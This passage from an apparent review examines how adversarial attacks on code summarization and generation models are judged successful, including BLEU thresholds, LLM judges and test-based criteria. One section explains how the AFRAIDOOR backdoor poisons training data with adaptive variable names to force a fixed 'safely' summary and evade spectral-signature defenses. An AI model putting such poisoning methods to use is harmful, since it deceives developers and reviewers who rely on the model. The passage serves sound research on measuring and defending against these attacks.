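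The same argument applies to Du and colleagues, whose most effective attack reached a BLEU of 0 on 93.80% of CodeBERT's summaries. It is much more plausible that these summaries had no four-word matches left with the reference than that they shared no words with it, not even "a" or "the". If so, Du and colleagues' phrase "does not match at all" misdescribes their results.

Zeng and colleagues may also have scored CodeBERT with different formulas before and after the attack. The clean score of 18.72 in their table of attacks also appears in their ordinary evaluation of the model. If the ordinary evaluation used smoothing and the attack did not, part of the fall from 18.72 to 2.30 comes from the change of formula. The effect could be large, since the paraphrase above scores 24.6 with smoothing and 0 without it.

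Even "NLTK without smoothing" may not fully describe how BLEU was computed. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* found that BLEU software used in earlier work gave different results in different versions of the package, and sometimes gave scores above 100%. A study that uses the zero rule needs to state the package, its version and the smoothing method.

### Success rates under the rule

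Du and colleagues randomly sampled 4,000 Java examples from the test set of CodeSearchNet, a public collection of functions and their comments. They attacked CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART, whose average BLEU-4 scores before the attacks were 18.75, 15.36 and 17.60. The table gives the share of attacks that reached a BLEU of 0 and the average number of times each attack queried CodeBERT per program.

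| Attack | What it changes | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | PLBART | Queries (CodeBERT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | Names, with random replacements over up to 100 rounds | 93.80% | 87.11% | 90.76% | 395 |
| WIR-Random | Names, the most influential first, with random replacements | 79.84% | 52.90% | 62.00% | 90 |
| ACCENT | Names, with similar replacements | 64.85% | 21.17% | 53.73% | 36 |
| ALERT | Names, with replacements that a language model predicts from the context | 48.58% | 23.50% | 54.37% | 566 |
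| StyleTransfer | Structure, such as `for` loops turned into `while` loops | 29.97% | 6.71% | 14.45% | 369 |

The version of ACCENT in this table is stronger than the original. Du and colleagues raised the number of candidate replacements for each name from five to 30 and removed the limit on how many names ACCENT could replace.

An attack needs only one working variant to succeed, so MHM's 93.80% means that a search over hundreds of renamings nearly always finds one that removes the last shared phrase (if BLEU was unsmoothed). It doesn't mean that a typical random renaming has a 94% chance of ruining a summary.

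Much of the effect comes from the first line of the method. When Du and colleagues let MHM replace just one identifier, chosen from the method's name and parameters, it succeeded against CodeBERT on 61.32% of the programs. Three replacements there succeeded on 88.81%, compared with at most 35.14% for three replacements in any other kind of statement they tested. This makes sense because a method called `remove` gives the model the word "removes", while a random name gives it nothing useful. A human reader would also lose that clue, so some of these zeros may reflect missing information more than a fault in the model.

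StyleTransfer's lower rates are in some ways better evidence. The attack rewrites loops, reorders statements and adds dead code or log messages, but it keeps the existing names, so the reference summary should still fit. CodeBERT's output still fell to a BLEU score of zero for nearly 30% of the programs. However, Du and colleagues allowed up to 500 variants of each program, and an output that switched to another correct wording would also count as a success.

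Du and colleagues then built their own attack, BeamAttack, which works through the kinds of statement in order of expected effect and keeps several promising variants at once. Like ALERT, it gets its replacement names from a language model. On the same data, BeamAttack succeeded slightly more often than ALERT: 51.46% against 48.58% on CodeBERT, and 58.29% against 54.37% on PLBART. The advantage was larger on a second Java dataset, TL-CodeSum, where BeamAttack reached 44.23% on CodeBERT and ALERT 31.87%.

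Strike combines both kinds of change. A language model first proposes structural edits, which insert dead code, rewrite control structures or reorder statements. If none of them brings BLEU-4 to 0, the attack then replaces names with similar ones. Duan and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the changed program also passes static checks for the kind of edit involved.

Strike succeeded on 89.98% of the eligible programs (those with a clean score above 0) for CodeBERT and 66.31% for CodeGPT. The average over three models was 73.51%, which implies about 64% for the third, CodeT5. Strike needed an average of 155 queries to CodeBERT and 241 to CodeGPT, plus about four requests per program to OpenChat-3.5, the language model that proposes the edits. Replacing OpenChat-3.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5 nano changed the success rates only moderately, to 88.95% for CodeBERT and 70.97% for CodeGPT.

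These rates are lower than MHM's, but that doesn't make Strike the weaker attack, because MHM can choose any random name, while Strike favours similar names and has to pass the checks. The two studies aren't directly comparable, even though they share the zero rule. Duan and colleagues report 62.50% for ALERT on CodeBERT, compared with 48.58% in the earlier study.

Selecting programs by a score of 0 also complicates tests of defences. Duan and colleagues retrained each model on examples from an attack and then scored it on a fixed set of programs that Strike had successfully attacked. After training on Strike's examples, CodeGPT scored 9.85 on this set and CodeT5 scored 12.34. Almost any change to a model would raise its average on this set, because a score of 0 cannot fall. A fairer comparison is with models trained on examples from other attacks. On the same kind of set, training on ALERT's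 examples gave CodeGPT 9.46 and CodeT5 10.92, so only about 0.4 and 1.4 points of the gain can be attributed to Strike's examples.

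## Does a lower score mean a worse summary?

All the BLEU criteria assume that the lower-scoring of two summaries is worse. Several groups have tested this by comparing the scores with programmers' ratings of code summaries. They used model outputs produced without an attack, so their results may not fully apply to attacks.

### Averages over many summaries

*Reassessing Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Code Summarization Tasks* (Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova, 2021) examines how far apart two summarizers' scores must be before people reliably prefer the higher-scoring one. In the study, 226 annotators rated 2,292 summaries of Java methods for content, conciseness and fluency. The summaries came from five models, which gives only ten pairs to compare. As *Out of the BLEU* (2022) describes, the method therefore adds synthetic models by replacing some of a model's summaries with ones that people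 rated higher or lower. A metric is reliable if significant differences in its scores correspond to significant differences in the ratings.

Score differences of less than 2 points were unreliable. For differences of 2 to 5 points, chrF and METEOR, a word-overlap score that also credits synonyms, were highly reliable, but BLEU computed over a whole collection was still unreliable.

This casts doubt on some of the smaller attack results. Jha and Reddy's attack lowered CodeBERT's average BLEU by 2.96 points, and ACCENT lowered Rencos's by 3.32. Neither drop is good evidence that people would find the summaries worse. ACCENT also caused a 31-point drop on the Transformer, which is far outside the doubtful range.

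### Single summaries

In *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization*, Haque, Eberhart and colleagues (2022) tested metric scores on individual summaries, which is also how attack criteria use them. They hired 30 professional Java programmers, who each worked through the same 210 methods. The programmers first saw each method with either a generated summary or the reference summary, and rated that summary's accuracy, completeness and conciseness. They then saw the other summary and rated how similar the two were.

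The researchers compared BLEU with embeddings, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings can give "gracefully shutdown the application" and "exits the event" similar lists, although the phrases share only the word "the". The table shows rank correlations with the programmers' ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

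| Score | Correlation with rated similarity | Correlation with rated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| SentenceBERT (an embedding) | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The programmers' own similarity ratings | – | 0.55 |

SentenceBERT does better than BLEU, but the last row suggests a limit to how much a better similarity score can help. Even people's own ratings of similarity to the reference predict accuracy only moderately well. A better score therefore won't fix this problem with criteria based on an output's similarity to the reference.

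Part of the problem is the quality of the reference summaries. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree that the summary is accurate) to 4 (strongly disagree), the references averaged about 3.05, worse than the 2.64 of a fairly simple summarizer, though they did better on completeness. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap with newer models in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*. Their raters gave the original programmers' Java comments 2.97 out of 5 for content and GPT-4-turbo's summaries 4.68.

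### Two ways to get the verdict wrong

Besides penalizing correct paraphrases, as in the earlier examples, BLEU can give a high score to a false claim. Suppose the reference for a method called `isEmpty` is "returns true if the list contains no elements", and the model's clean output is identical, so it scores 100. Here are two possible attacked outputs:

| Attacked output | Correct? | BLEU without smoothing | BLEU with add-one smoothing |
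|---|---|---|---|
| "checks whether the list is empty" | Yes | 0 | 19.6 |
| "returns false if the list contains no elements" | No | 70.7 | 74.8 |

The first output is a harmless paraphrase, but its BLEU score falls by more than half under either formula, and without smoothing it also meets the zero rule. The second output describes the opposite of what the method does, but the attack fails under both rules.

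The second error also occurs in real output. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a method deletes an instance of a class and then removes the class itself if that was the last instance. The model's clean output matched the 19-word reference except that it had "first" instead of "last". By the textbook formula, ignoring punctuation, it scores 86.6. A retrained model's output on the renamed code had "last" correct but began with "remove" where the reference has "delete", and it scores 94.3. The false claim lowers the score more than the synonym does only because of the word's position. Changing a word inside a sentence breaks more word sequences than changing one at the start.

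Embeddings should help more with paraphrases than with false claims. They learn from how people use words, and "true" and "false" turn up in much the same places. Bae, Na and colleagues (2026), in *ReFEree*, provide a test. They had ChatGPT write long summaries of 1,825 Python and 230 Java functions, with at least one false sentence planted in each summary. Each summary then got a label from 1 to 5 for its consistency with the code. These are the rank correlations with the labels:

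| Method | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| A language model asked to judge the summary | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| ReFEree | 0.49 | 0.50 |

On the Python functions, BLEU and SentenceBERT were practically useless for finding the planted errors. The judge's advantage may be somewhat inflated, because language models proposed the labels and three people then corrected them.

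ReFEree also uses a language model, but it splits the summary into sentences, looks up the other code that the function depends on, and checks each sentence for four faults: a wrong name, a wrong type, a wrong description of what the code does, and irrelevant content. The score is the share of checks that the summary passes. The individual checks are more useful than the score for judging whether an attack succeeded, because a five-sentence summary with one false statement can pass 19 of its 20 checks and score 0.95, even if that statement would mislead a programmer.

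### How well model judges agree with people

For ordinary summaries, the best language-model judges agree with people moderately well. Crupi and colleagues had nine people rate 1,163 summaries of long Java and Python functions, with three ratings per summary. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median human rating of content was 0.58 for Java and 0.63 for Python. GPT-3.5-turbo scored only 0.18 and 0.17. The three CodeLlama models had no useful agreement, and two of them gave nearly every summary a 4. A criterion that specifies only that a language model judged the summaries is therefore incomplete, because the choice of model can determine whether the ratings are informative.

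*Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation* (Robinson and Kummerfeld, 2025) compares judges with older scores on two existing sets of ratings. In the ratings from Roy and colleagues, the correlation with overall quality was 0.28 for BLEU, 0.36 for SentenceBERT, 0.43 for a newer embedding called voyage-code-3, and 0.47 for Anthropic's Claude. The difference between Claude and voyage-code-3 was not statistically significant. Claude did about as well without the reference summary (0.46), so a judge can also score summaries of undocumented code.

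These correlations are all low partly because the raters disagreed with each other. Crupi and colleagues measured an agreement of only about 0.2 on content in the same data, so they collected their own ratings. With written guidelines, their raters reached an agreement of 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python.

The evidence for judges is mixed. The review *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026) includes one study in which a judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.59 to 0.84, but another in which word-overlap scores agreed well with human judgment.

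Judges also have biases, though not always the expected ones. Robinson and Kummerfeld found almost no preference for longer summaries. Claude gave its own summaries the highest possible rating in 92.7% of cases, which suggests self-preference, although some of those summaries may have been good. Robinson and Kummerfeld's GPT-based judge ranked the GPT-4-based summarizers last, and Crupi and colleagues found no self-preference in GPT-4-turbo's ratings of summaries.

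The edits that mislead a summarizer may also mislead the judge, which is a more serious problem for attack research. Crupi and colleagues took functions that GPT-4-turbo had rightly judged correct, rewrote them without changing their behavior, and asked it to judge them again. Much like attacks, the rewrites swapped `for` and `while` loops, renamed a variable or added dead code. GPT-4-turbo changed its verdict on 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), replacing variable names with random strings made judges rate code more favorably, and longer strings had a larger effect. Both experiments tested judgments of code, not of summaries, and newer judges may be less sensitive to such edits, but a judge that checks a summary against the code still has to read that code.

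### When the reference stops being right

Checking a summary against the code avoids the problem of a poor reference, but it doesn't settle what the right summary is after a renaming. The earlier change from `avg_velocity(distance, time)` to `density(mass, volume)`, for example, leaves the calculation the same. Suppose the reference is "calculates the average velocity from distance and time", and the output after the attack is "calculates the density from mass and volume". The two share no three-word sequence, so BLEU without smoothing is 0 and the attack counts as a complete success.

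Zhou and colleagues reject that verdict. They don't count the renamed program as an adversarial example, because the new names call for a different comment. This treats names as legitimate evidence of purpose, which seems right when they aren't chosen to mislead. Without the names, a reader couldn't tell that the function's numbers are distances and times. Programmers seem to accept summaries based on names, too. For a method called `buildSpatialQueryString`, participants in Haque and colleagues' study rated "build a query from the given string" as more accurate than the reference summary, though less complete.

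The opposing view is that a summary should describe what the code does. The two versions return the same result for every pair of numbers, so a model that did this would summarize them identically. Names can be out of date or chosen by an attacker to mislead, and someone who reads the summary instead of the code needs protection from both. On this view, the switch to "density" shows that the model relied on the names.

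Under a strict behavioral view, though, the clean output is also unsupported. The code shows only that the function divides the first number by the second, and "average velocity" goes beyond that just as "density" does. A researcher can still count the attack as a success if any change in meaning is enough, but not if the attack has to turn a good summary into a bad one. Calling "velocity" right and "density" wrong requires a fact from outside the function, such as that the rest of the program still passes it distances and times.

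The two positions agree more often than this example suggests. In the table, success means that a good summary became a bad one.

| Renaming and attacked output | Only behavior counts | Names are evidence too |
|---|---|---|
| `avg_velocity` becomes `density`: "calculates the density from mass and volume" | No success, because the clean summary was already unsupported | No success, because the summary fits the new names |
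| A method that removes an item becomes `addItem`: "adds an item to the list" | Success | Success, because the body contradicts the name |
| `avg_velocity(distance, time)` becomes `f(a, b)`: "divides a by b" | No success | No success, because the names no longer say more |

If the original comment in the second row was "removes an item from the list", the unsmoothed zero rule counts all three as successes. The third row has the same problem as MHM's random names, which remove information the summary needs.

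Zhou and colleagues limit each name to five similar candidates, which probably excludes many cases like the first. But the algorithm sets no minimum similarity, so a name without close neighbors gets distant replacements. The similarity measure also relies on the words that surround each name, and opposites such as `min` and `max` tend to have similar surroundings, so even a close replacement can require a different summary.

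### Comparing with the clean output instead

A researcher can drop the reference and compare the attacked output with the clean one. This works for undocumented code, and it can catch cases where the two summaries have quite different meanings but get the same score against a reference.

But the clean output may be wrong. If an attack had changed "first such instance" to the correct "last such instance" in the earlier example, a comparison with the clean output would count the correction as damage. If the attacked output had repeated the error, the model would have looked perfectly robust. The comparison doesn't settle the velocity case either, because the summary's meaning did change and someone still has to decide whether it should have.

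*Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) describes a procedure that would suit this comparison, although the paper uses it to compare summaries from different systems. A judge receives two summaries and returns a label (agree, mostly agree or disagree), a score from 0 to 10, and separate lists of contradictions and missing details. The judge is told to focus on purpose, logic, inputs and outputs, and to discount differences in wording. It should therefore accept the paraphrase of the `isEmpty` summary and reject the version with "false". However, a contradiction only shows that at least one of the two summaries is wrong, so a second check against the code is needed to find out which.

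Under a reasonable criterion that combines the two checks, an attack succeeds if the clean summary makes no false claim about the code and the attacked summary makes at least one. The reference summary can then help with unclear cases instead of serving as the standard for all of them.

### What a judge-based criterion has to fix in advance

The researcher first has to choose which version of the code the judge reads, which means taking a side in the dispute about names. A judge that reads the original code will call "density" wrong. One that reads the renamed code will probably accept it, but it also sees the edit that was meant to mislead the summarizer. The judge could instead read the code with neutral names such as `a` and `b`, but it would then test behavior alone and reject many good summaries for being too specific.

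The instructions should also say how to weigh names against the function's body. *Context Matters* (Petrachini, França and Araújo, 2026), a study of how surrounding code affects summaries, gives its judge a similar order of priority. The judge has to treat the function's body as the primary evidence, use the surrounding code only to clarify intent, and penalize claims that the code does not support. The study also uses a judge from a different model family than the summarizers and shuffles the order of the candidates. However, its judge has to rank the candidates without ties, which would not suit attacks. If the clean and attacked summaries are equally good, a forced choice would make the attacked one lose about half the time.

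False claims and omissions need separate rules. The summary "Build a query from the given string" leaves out that the query is spatial, but it isn't false. Researchers who want to count serious omissions as damage should specify in advance which details a summary must contain. Otherwise, almost any shorter summary could count as a successful attack.

The model that guides an attack's search should not also decide whether the attack succeeded. An attack that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the one with the lowest score will find bad summaries, but it will also find good summaries that the scorer gets wrong, whether the scorer is BLEU or a judge. Using the judge only to score the final result is also cheaper. Robinson and Kummerfeld paid about 2.4 cents per rating with Claude. At that price, judging all of MHM's 395 queries per program would cost about $9.50 per program, or some $38,000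 for the 4,000 programs that Du and colleagues sampled. Judging only the clean and attacked summaries would cost under $200 for all 4,000.

Judging only the end result could give a success rate that understates what the attack can do. A search that stops at the first BLEU of 0 may stop at a harmless paraphrase, even when a later variant would have produced a false summary.

The judge's threshold also needs to be checked against human ratings, particularly of attacked outputs. Zhou and colleagues asked six graduate students to rate comments, but the ratings compared three ways of training the model, not clean outputs with attacked ones. A useful check would give raters written guidelines and hide which summary came from the attack. It would also include both attacks the judge counted as successes and those it counted as failures, because any reversed fact the judge missed would be among the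 failures.

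## What counts as success when the output is a short name or a text chosen by the attacker?

In several early attacks on "code summarization" or "program summarization", the victim models read the body of a method and predicted its name instead of writing a sentence about it. A name is short enough to check without BLEU or a judge, though researchers still count wrong names in different ways. Success is also easier to check when the attacker wants one particular output, such as a sentence that calls the code safe.

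### Names as summaries

*code2seq* (2018), which introduced one of the models these papers attack, argues that method names make a good benchmark because names in open-source Java projects tend to be short and precise, and a method's body is often a complete unit. The model predicts a name as a series of sub-words, so `setMaxConnectionsPerServer` becomes "set max connections per server". The average name has about three sub-words, so unsmoothed BLEU-4 would give most predictions a score of 0 even when they are exactly right.

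When a model has to predict a method's name, researchers remove that name from the input, so an attacker can't change it. But when Du and colleagues attacked models that write sentences, changing names in a method's first line did the most damage. This difference alone makes it risky to apply a success rate from one kind of "summarization" to the other.

### Three ways to count a wrong name

Yefet and colleagues apply the label-flip criterion to the whole method name, so an untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the model's correct prediction to any of the roughly 200,000 other names. Renaming a single variable succeeded on 94% of the methods that the model had named correctly.

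Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, also define success as a changed prediction, but they report the damage as a fall in F1. This score combines precision $P$, the share of predicted sub-words that belong to the correct name, with recall $R$, the share of the correct name's sub-words that the model predicted:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

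The attack tries eight kinds of edit, such as adding a print statement or renaming a parameter, and keeps the one that reduces the model's performance most. On one Java dataset, it lowered a model's F1 from 37.8 to 23.3 (out of 100). The test set includes methods that the model named wrongly before the attack, and the average F1 doesn't show how many names changed.

The third count comes from Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations*. They do report an "attack success rate", but they count sub-words, not programs:

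$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{sub-words right before the attack and wrong after it}}{\text{sub-words right before the attack}}.$$

Suppose the correct name is `set_item` and the model predicted it before the attack. The table scores four possible attacked outputs.

| Attacked output | Changed name? | F1 after the attack | Sub-words lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_item` | Yes | 0.5 | 1 of 2 |
| `store_item` | Yes | 0.5 | 1 of 2 |
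| `new_set_item` | Yes | 0.8 | 0 or 2 of 2 |
| `delete` | Yes | 0 | 2 of 2 |

With `get_item` as the output, the attack succeeds completely under the first criterion and counts as half a success under the third. F1 falls by half, but without a threshold, this drop doesn't establish whether the attack succeeded. None of the criteria distinguishes `get_item`, which describes the opposite operation, from `store_item`, a reasonable name for the same method.

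The count for `new_set_item` depends on whether sub-words must match by position, which the formula doesn't specify. If they must, the extra `new` at the front shifts `set` and `item`, so both count as wrong. If a sub-word can match anywhere in the name, both still count as correct.

Short names have the same problem with synonyms as sentences do. In an example from Ramakrishnan and colleagues, a model correctly named a method `indexOfTarget`, then switched to `search` after they added logging statements. The two names share no sub-words, so F1 falls from 1 to 0, but `search` is a fair name for a method that looks for a target. The change shows that the model is sensitive to irrelevant statements, but it is weaker evidence that the new name is bad.

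### What half the sub-words means

Srikant and colleagues attack only programs whose names the model got entirely right, which leaves 2,800 Python programs and 2,300 Java programs. Their attack chooses both where to edit a program and which word to put there. The baseline, derived from the attack by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, chooses the place at random and optimizes only the word.

| Programs | Places the attack may edit | Baseline ASR | Best ASR | F1 after the best attack |
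|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1 | 19.87% | 30.25% | 69.52 |
| Python | 5 | 37.50% | 51.68% | 47.92 |
| Java | 1 | 22.93% | 29.08% | 63.90 |
| Java | 5 | 33.16% | 40.53% | 51.91 |

The 52% improvement claimed in the paper's abstract is the relative gain from 19.87% to 30.25%, a difference of about 10 percentage points. It is easy to confuse with the 51.68% success rate in the next row.

If all names had the same length, a rate of 51.68% could mean that about half of them lost every sub-word, or that all of them lost about half their sub-words, so the rate isn't the share of names that the attack changed. Under Yefet and colleagues' criterion, the same outputs could give a success rate anywhere from about 52% to 100%.

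The success rate also adds little to F1 here. The model got every eligible name fully right before the attack, so the success rate is the share of expected sub-words that it lost, which is 1 minus recall if position doesn't matter. For Python with five edits, recall would be 48.32%, almost the same as the F1 of 47.92. For Java, recall would be 59.47% and F1 is 51.91. This larger gap suggests that the attacked model also added wrong sub-words, which lower F1 but don't affect the success rate.

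Random edits had an ASR of 0.00% for both languages in this study. This is surprising because Ramakrishnan and colleagues lowered the F1 of a similar model by up to 4 points with randomly chosen words. The choice of eligible programs may partly explain the difference, since a model's prediction is probably harder to change when the model gets the name entirely right.

### When the attacker wants a particular output

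In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the output in advance, and the attack succeeds only if the model produces it. The researcher therefore doesn't need to measure how bad the output is or set a threshold for damage. If the target is `contains` and the model changes its answer from `sort` to `escape`, the attack fails, even though `escape` is wrong.

Yefet and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on the same model, again by renaming one variable. They drew ten target names at random from those that were common in the training data. The untargeted attack succeeded on 94% of methods, and the targeted one on anything from 17% to 90%, depending on the target:

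| Target name | Success rate |
|---|---|
| `mergeFrom` | 89.6% |
| `init` | 51.6% |
| `load` | 44.4% |
| `add` | 31.4% |
| `clear` | 17.2% |

The average success rate over all ten targets is about 39%. The paper's headline figure of "up to 89%" is for the easiest target alone, so a targeted success rate means little unless the researchers also say how they chose the target.

A targeted attack has to be harder than an untargeted one if the search is equally good, because every targeted success is also an untargeted success (as long as the target isn't the right answer). How much harder depends on the number of wrong answers available. In a second task, the model had to pick the right variable for a blank from two to five candidates. The untargeted attack succeeded on 42% of examples and the targeted attack on 31%, a much smaller gap than with 200,000 names.

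### AFRAIDOOR, a backdoor with a fixed target

Most results on targeted attacks against code summarization come from backdoors, which an attacker plants through the training data. A test-time attack only changes the input to a trained model.

In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) built a backdoor called AFRAIDOOR for both summarization and method-name prediction. The target summary is "This function is to load train data from the disk safely", and the target name is "Load data". They trained a small model on clean code, then used it to poison 5% of the training examples. In each poisoned function, they changed the variable names to ones that push the small model toward the target, and replaced the real summary or method name with the target. The new variable names differ from function to function, so a defender has no fixed trigger text to search for.

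The attack succeeds only if the output equals the target exactly. The success rate is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{inputs with a trigger whose output equals the target}}{\text{all inputs with a trigger}}.$$

To measure success under a defense, the researchers use the spectral signature method, which Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) adapted to code in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*. The method removes training examples whose internal representations stand out from the rest, and the developer then retrains the model. The defense also screens test inputs. If it catches a triggered input, that input stays in the denominator of the success rate and counts as a failed attack, which is sensible because the attack did fail.

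The table gives averages over three victim models (CodeBERT, PLBART and CodeT5). The comparison attack inserts the same piece of dead code into every function.

| Task | Attack | No defense | With defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | AFRAIDOOR | 95.94% | 92.98% |
| Summarization | Fixed dead code | 100% | 8.23% |
| Method names | AFRAIDOOR | 97.77% | 77.05% |
| Method names | Fixed dead code | 100% | 12.71% |

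(For PLBART on method names, the paper prints 86.86% with the defense. The drop printed beside it and the average both imply 76.86%.)

The fixed trigger looks slightly better than AFRAIDOOR without the defense but does much worse with it, because the defense found about 95% of the fixed triggers in the summarization data and only 1.4% of AFRAIDOOR's. In the method-name data, the defense found about 30% of AFRAIDOOR's triggers, which fits the larger drop there. Without a defense, AFRAIDOOR failed mostly on shorter functions, which have fewer variables to rename.

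### How closely the output has to match

The strictest criterion for a targeted attack is an exact match with the target. A looser one, used by *Seq2Sick* (2018) against general text models, is that the output contain all of the attacker's keywords. The paper leaves out ordinary untargeted attacks as trivial, because its method could easily succeed on 100% of inputs. A third criterion is sufficient similarity to the target, as in the earlier speech-translation study that set its threshold from six paraphrases.

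Suppose an attacker wants AFRAIDOOR's target sentence and the keyword is "safely". The last column shows what an ideal comparison of meaning would return.

| Output | Exact match | Keyword | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target, word for word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "loads train data from the disk safely" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "reads training data from disk without any risk" | No | No | Yes |
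| "does not load train data from the disk safely" | No | Yes | No |

Similarity fits the attacker's purpose best, since the third output would mislead a reviewer just as much as the first. But a real similarity score might also accept the fourth, because embeddings did badly at finding planted errors in summaries. Exact match almost never gives a false success, so it works well as a minimum for the success rate. It also suits a backdoor that memorizes one sentence. However, its result depends on the exact wording of the target. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) gives its target as "This function is load from the disk safely", so AFRAIDOOR's sentence would count as a failure there.

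Exact match works less well when the target varies with the input. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi tested a backdoor that always produces the name `create entry` and another that adds "new" before the name the model would otherwise have predicted. The fixed-name backdoor succeeded on 94% to 99.9% of triggered inputs, and the variable one on 17% to 70%.

Some of that gap may come from the criterion. If the model's clean output is `set_item`, the attack succeeds only if the attacked output is `new_set_item`. An output of `new_get_item` counts as a failure, although the word "new" suggests that the trigger worked. The trigger is dead code, which can change a predicted name even without a backdoor. On the Python data, the variable backdoor never succeeded more than 19% of the time, yet the defense found nearly all of the poisoned examples from the model's internal representations, so the model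 had apparently learned to recognize the trigger much better than the success rate suggests. Counting outputs that begin with "new" would have tested this directly.

### Why targeted and untargeted rates don't compare

AFRAIDOOR's 95.94% is not directly comparable to the 93.80% that MHM, the random renaming attack, reached on CodeBERT's summaries under the zero-BLEU rule. AFRAIDOOR's figure is the share of outputs that equal one sentence chosen by the attacker, while MHM's is the share that no longer have any four-word match with a reference (if BLEU was unsmoothed). An attack could score 100% on MHM's measure and 0% on AFRAIDOOR's.

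Targeted and untargeted success rates also have different chance levels. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how often a backdoored model produces the target when no trigger is present (*Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, also titled *Backdoors in Code Summarizers*). With 0.5% to 1% of the training data poisoned, this false trigger rate was mostly below 0.1%, while more than 99% of triggered inputs produced the target. When they poisoned only 20 of 454,451 training examples, using a fixed trigger, CodeT5 produced the target on 2.16% of triggered inputs. That is clear evidence of a backdoor, because a clean model would almost never write that exact sentence about unrelated code. If an untargeted attack changed 2.16% of summaries, the cause could be ordinary variation in the model's output.

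A short target such as "Load data" needs more care because it is the right name for some methods. Researchers should leave out examples where the target is already correct or where the model gives it without the trigger.

A backdoor attack's success rate also depends on how the developer trained the model. Wang, Yang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training data and found that the average success rate fell from over 80% to under 5% as they raised the batch size (the number of examples the model learns from at once) from 1 to 32. A test-time attack, by contrast, targets a model that has already been trained.

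A low targeted success rate doesn't show that a model is robust. After the defense, only 8.23% of the inputs with fixed dead code produced AFRAIDOOR's target sentence, but any other output counts as a failed attack, even a wrong summary. Checking whether the defense restored good summaries would require scoring the outputs for those same triggered inputs, and Yang, Xu and colleagues report BLEU only for clean inputs.

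## When do failing tests show that an attack on code generation worked?

When the output is a program, tests can show damage that a text-overlap score would miss. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the model InCoder-6B had to write a function that checks whether all the numbers in a list "are different from each other are not" (a slip for "or not"). It wrote `return len(set(data)) == len(data)`, which is correct because `set` removes duplicates. Automatic translation into another language and back changed the request to "see if all numbers differ from each other", and the model then wrote `!=` instead of `==`. The overlap score would hardly fall, because the programs differ by one character, but the new program gives the wrong answer for every list.

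### From passing to failing

Under the basic test-based criterion, an attack succeeds if the program from the original prompt passes every test and the program from the changed prompt fails at least one. Let $T(p)$ be 1 if program $p$ passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. For a model $f$, an original prompt $x$ and a changed prompt $x'$, the attack must achieve

$$T(f(x)) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad T(f(x')) = 0.$$

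The attack success rate is then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{problems that go from pass to fail}}{\text{problems that pass with the original prompt}}.$$

Using failing tests to judge an attack is much like checking whether a classifier's label flipped, except that many different programs can count as correct. Researchers don't need a reference text or a threshold.

The verdict still depends on whether the changed prompt describes the same task and whether the tests catch the faults that matter. If the attack renames the function, the tests must also call it by its new name, or every program will fail.

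All failures count equally, whether the program doesn't compile or returns a wrong answer. Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, found that changed prompts tended to cause compilation errors in Java and C++ but wrong results in JavaScript. A study concerned with harm should report the two separately, because a programmer will notice code that doesn't compile, while a wrong result can go unnoticed for a long time.

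### Several programs for one prompt

Models often choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a working program on one attempt and a broken one on the next. Chen and colleagues, who introduced HumanEval, therefore score models with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ programs passes all the tests.

To estimate it, suppose a model writes $n$ programs for a problem and $c$ of them pass. Someone then draws $k$ of the $n$ programs at random. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible draws, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only failing programs. Subtracting that share from 1 and averaging over all problems $x$ gives

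$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

For $k = 1$, pass@k is the average of $c/n$. If two of five programs pass, pass@1 is 0.4 and pass@2 is $1 - 3/10 = 0.7$.

The choice of $k$ can change how strong an attack looks. Suppose an attack reduces the number of passing programs from two in five to one in five:

| Measure | Original prompt | Changed prompt | Relative loss |
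|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 50% |
| pass@2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 43% |
| pass@5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The last row shows no damage because one working program is still enough to count as a success. This masking effect may be smaller over a whole benchmark. When Wang and colleagues generated 100 programs per prompt with CodeGen-16B, the relative loss stayed about the same as they raised $k$.

Many robustness studies avoid this choice by using greedy decoding, which always selects the most likely next token. They generate one program per prompt, so pass@1 is the share of problems the model solves.

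### ReCode's three measures

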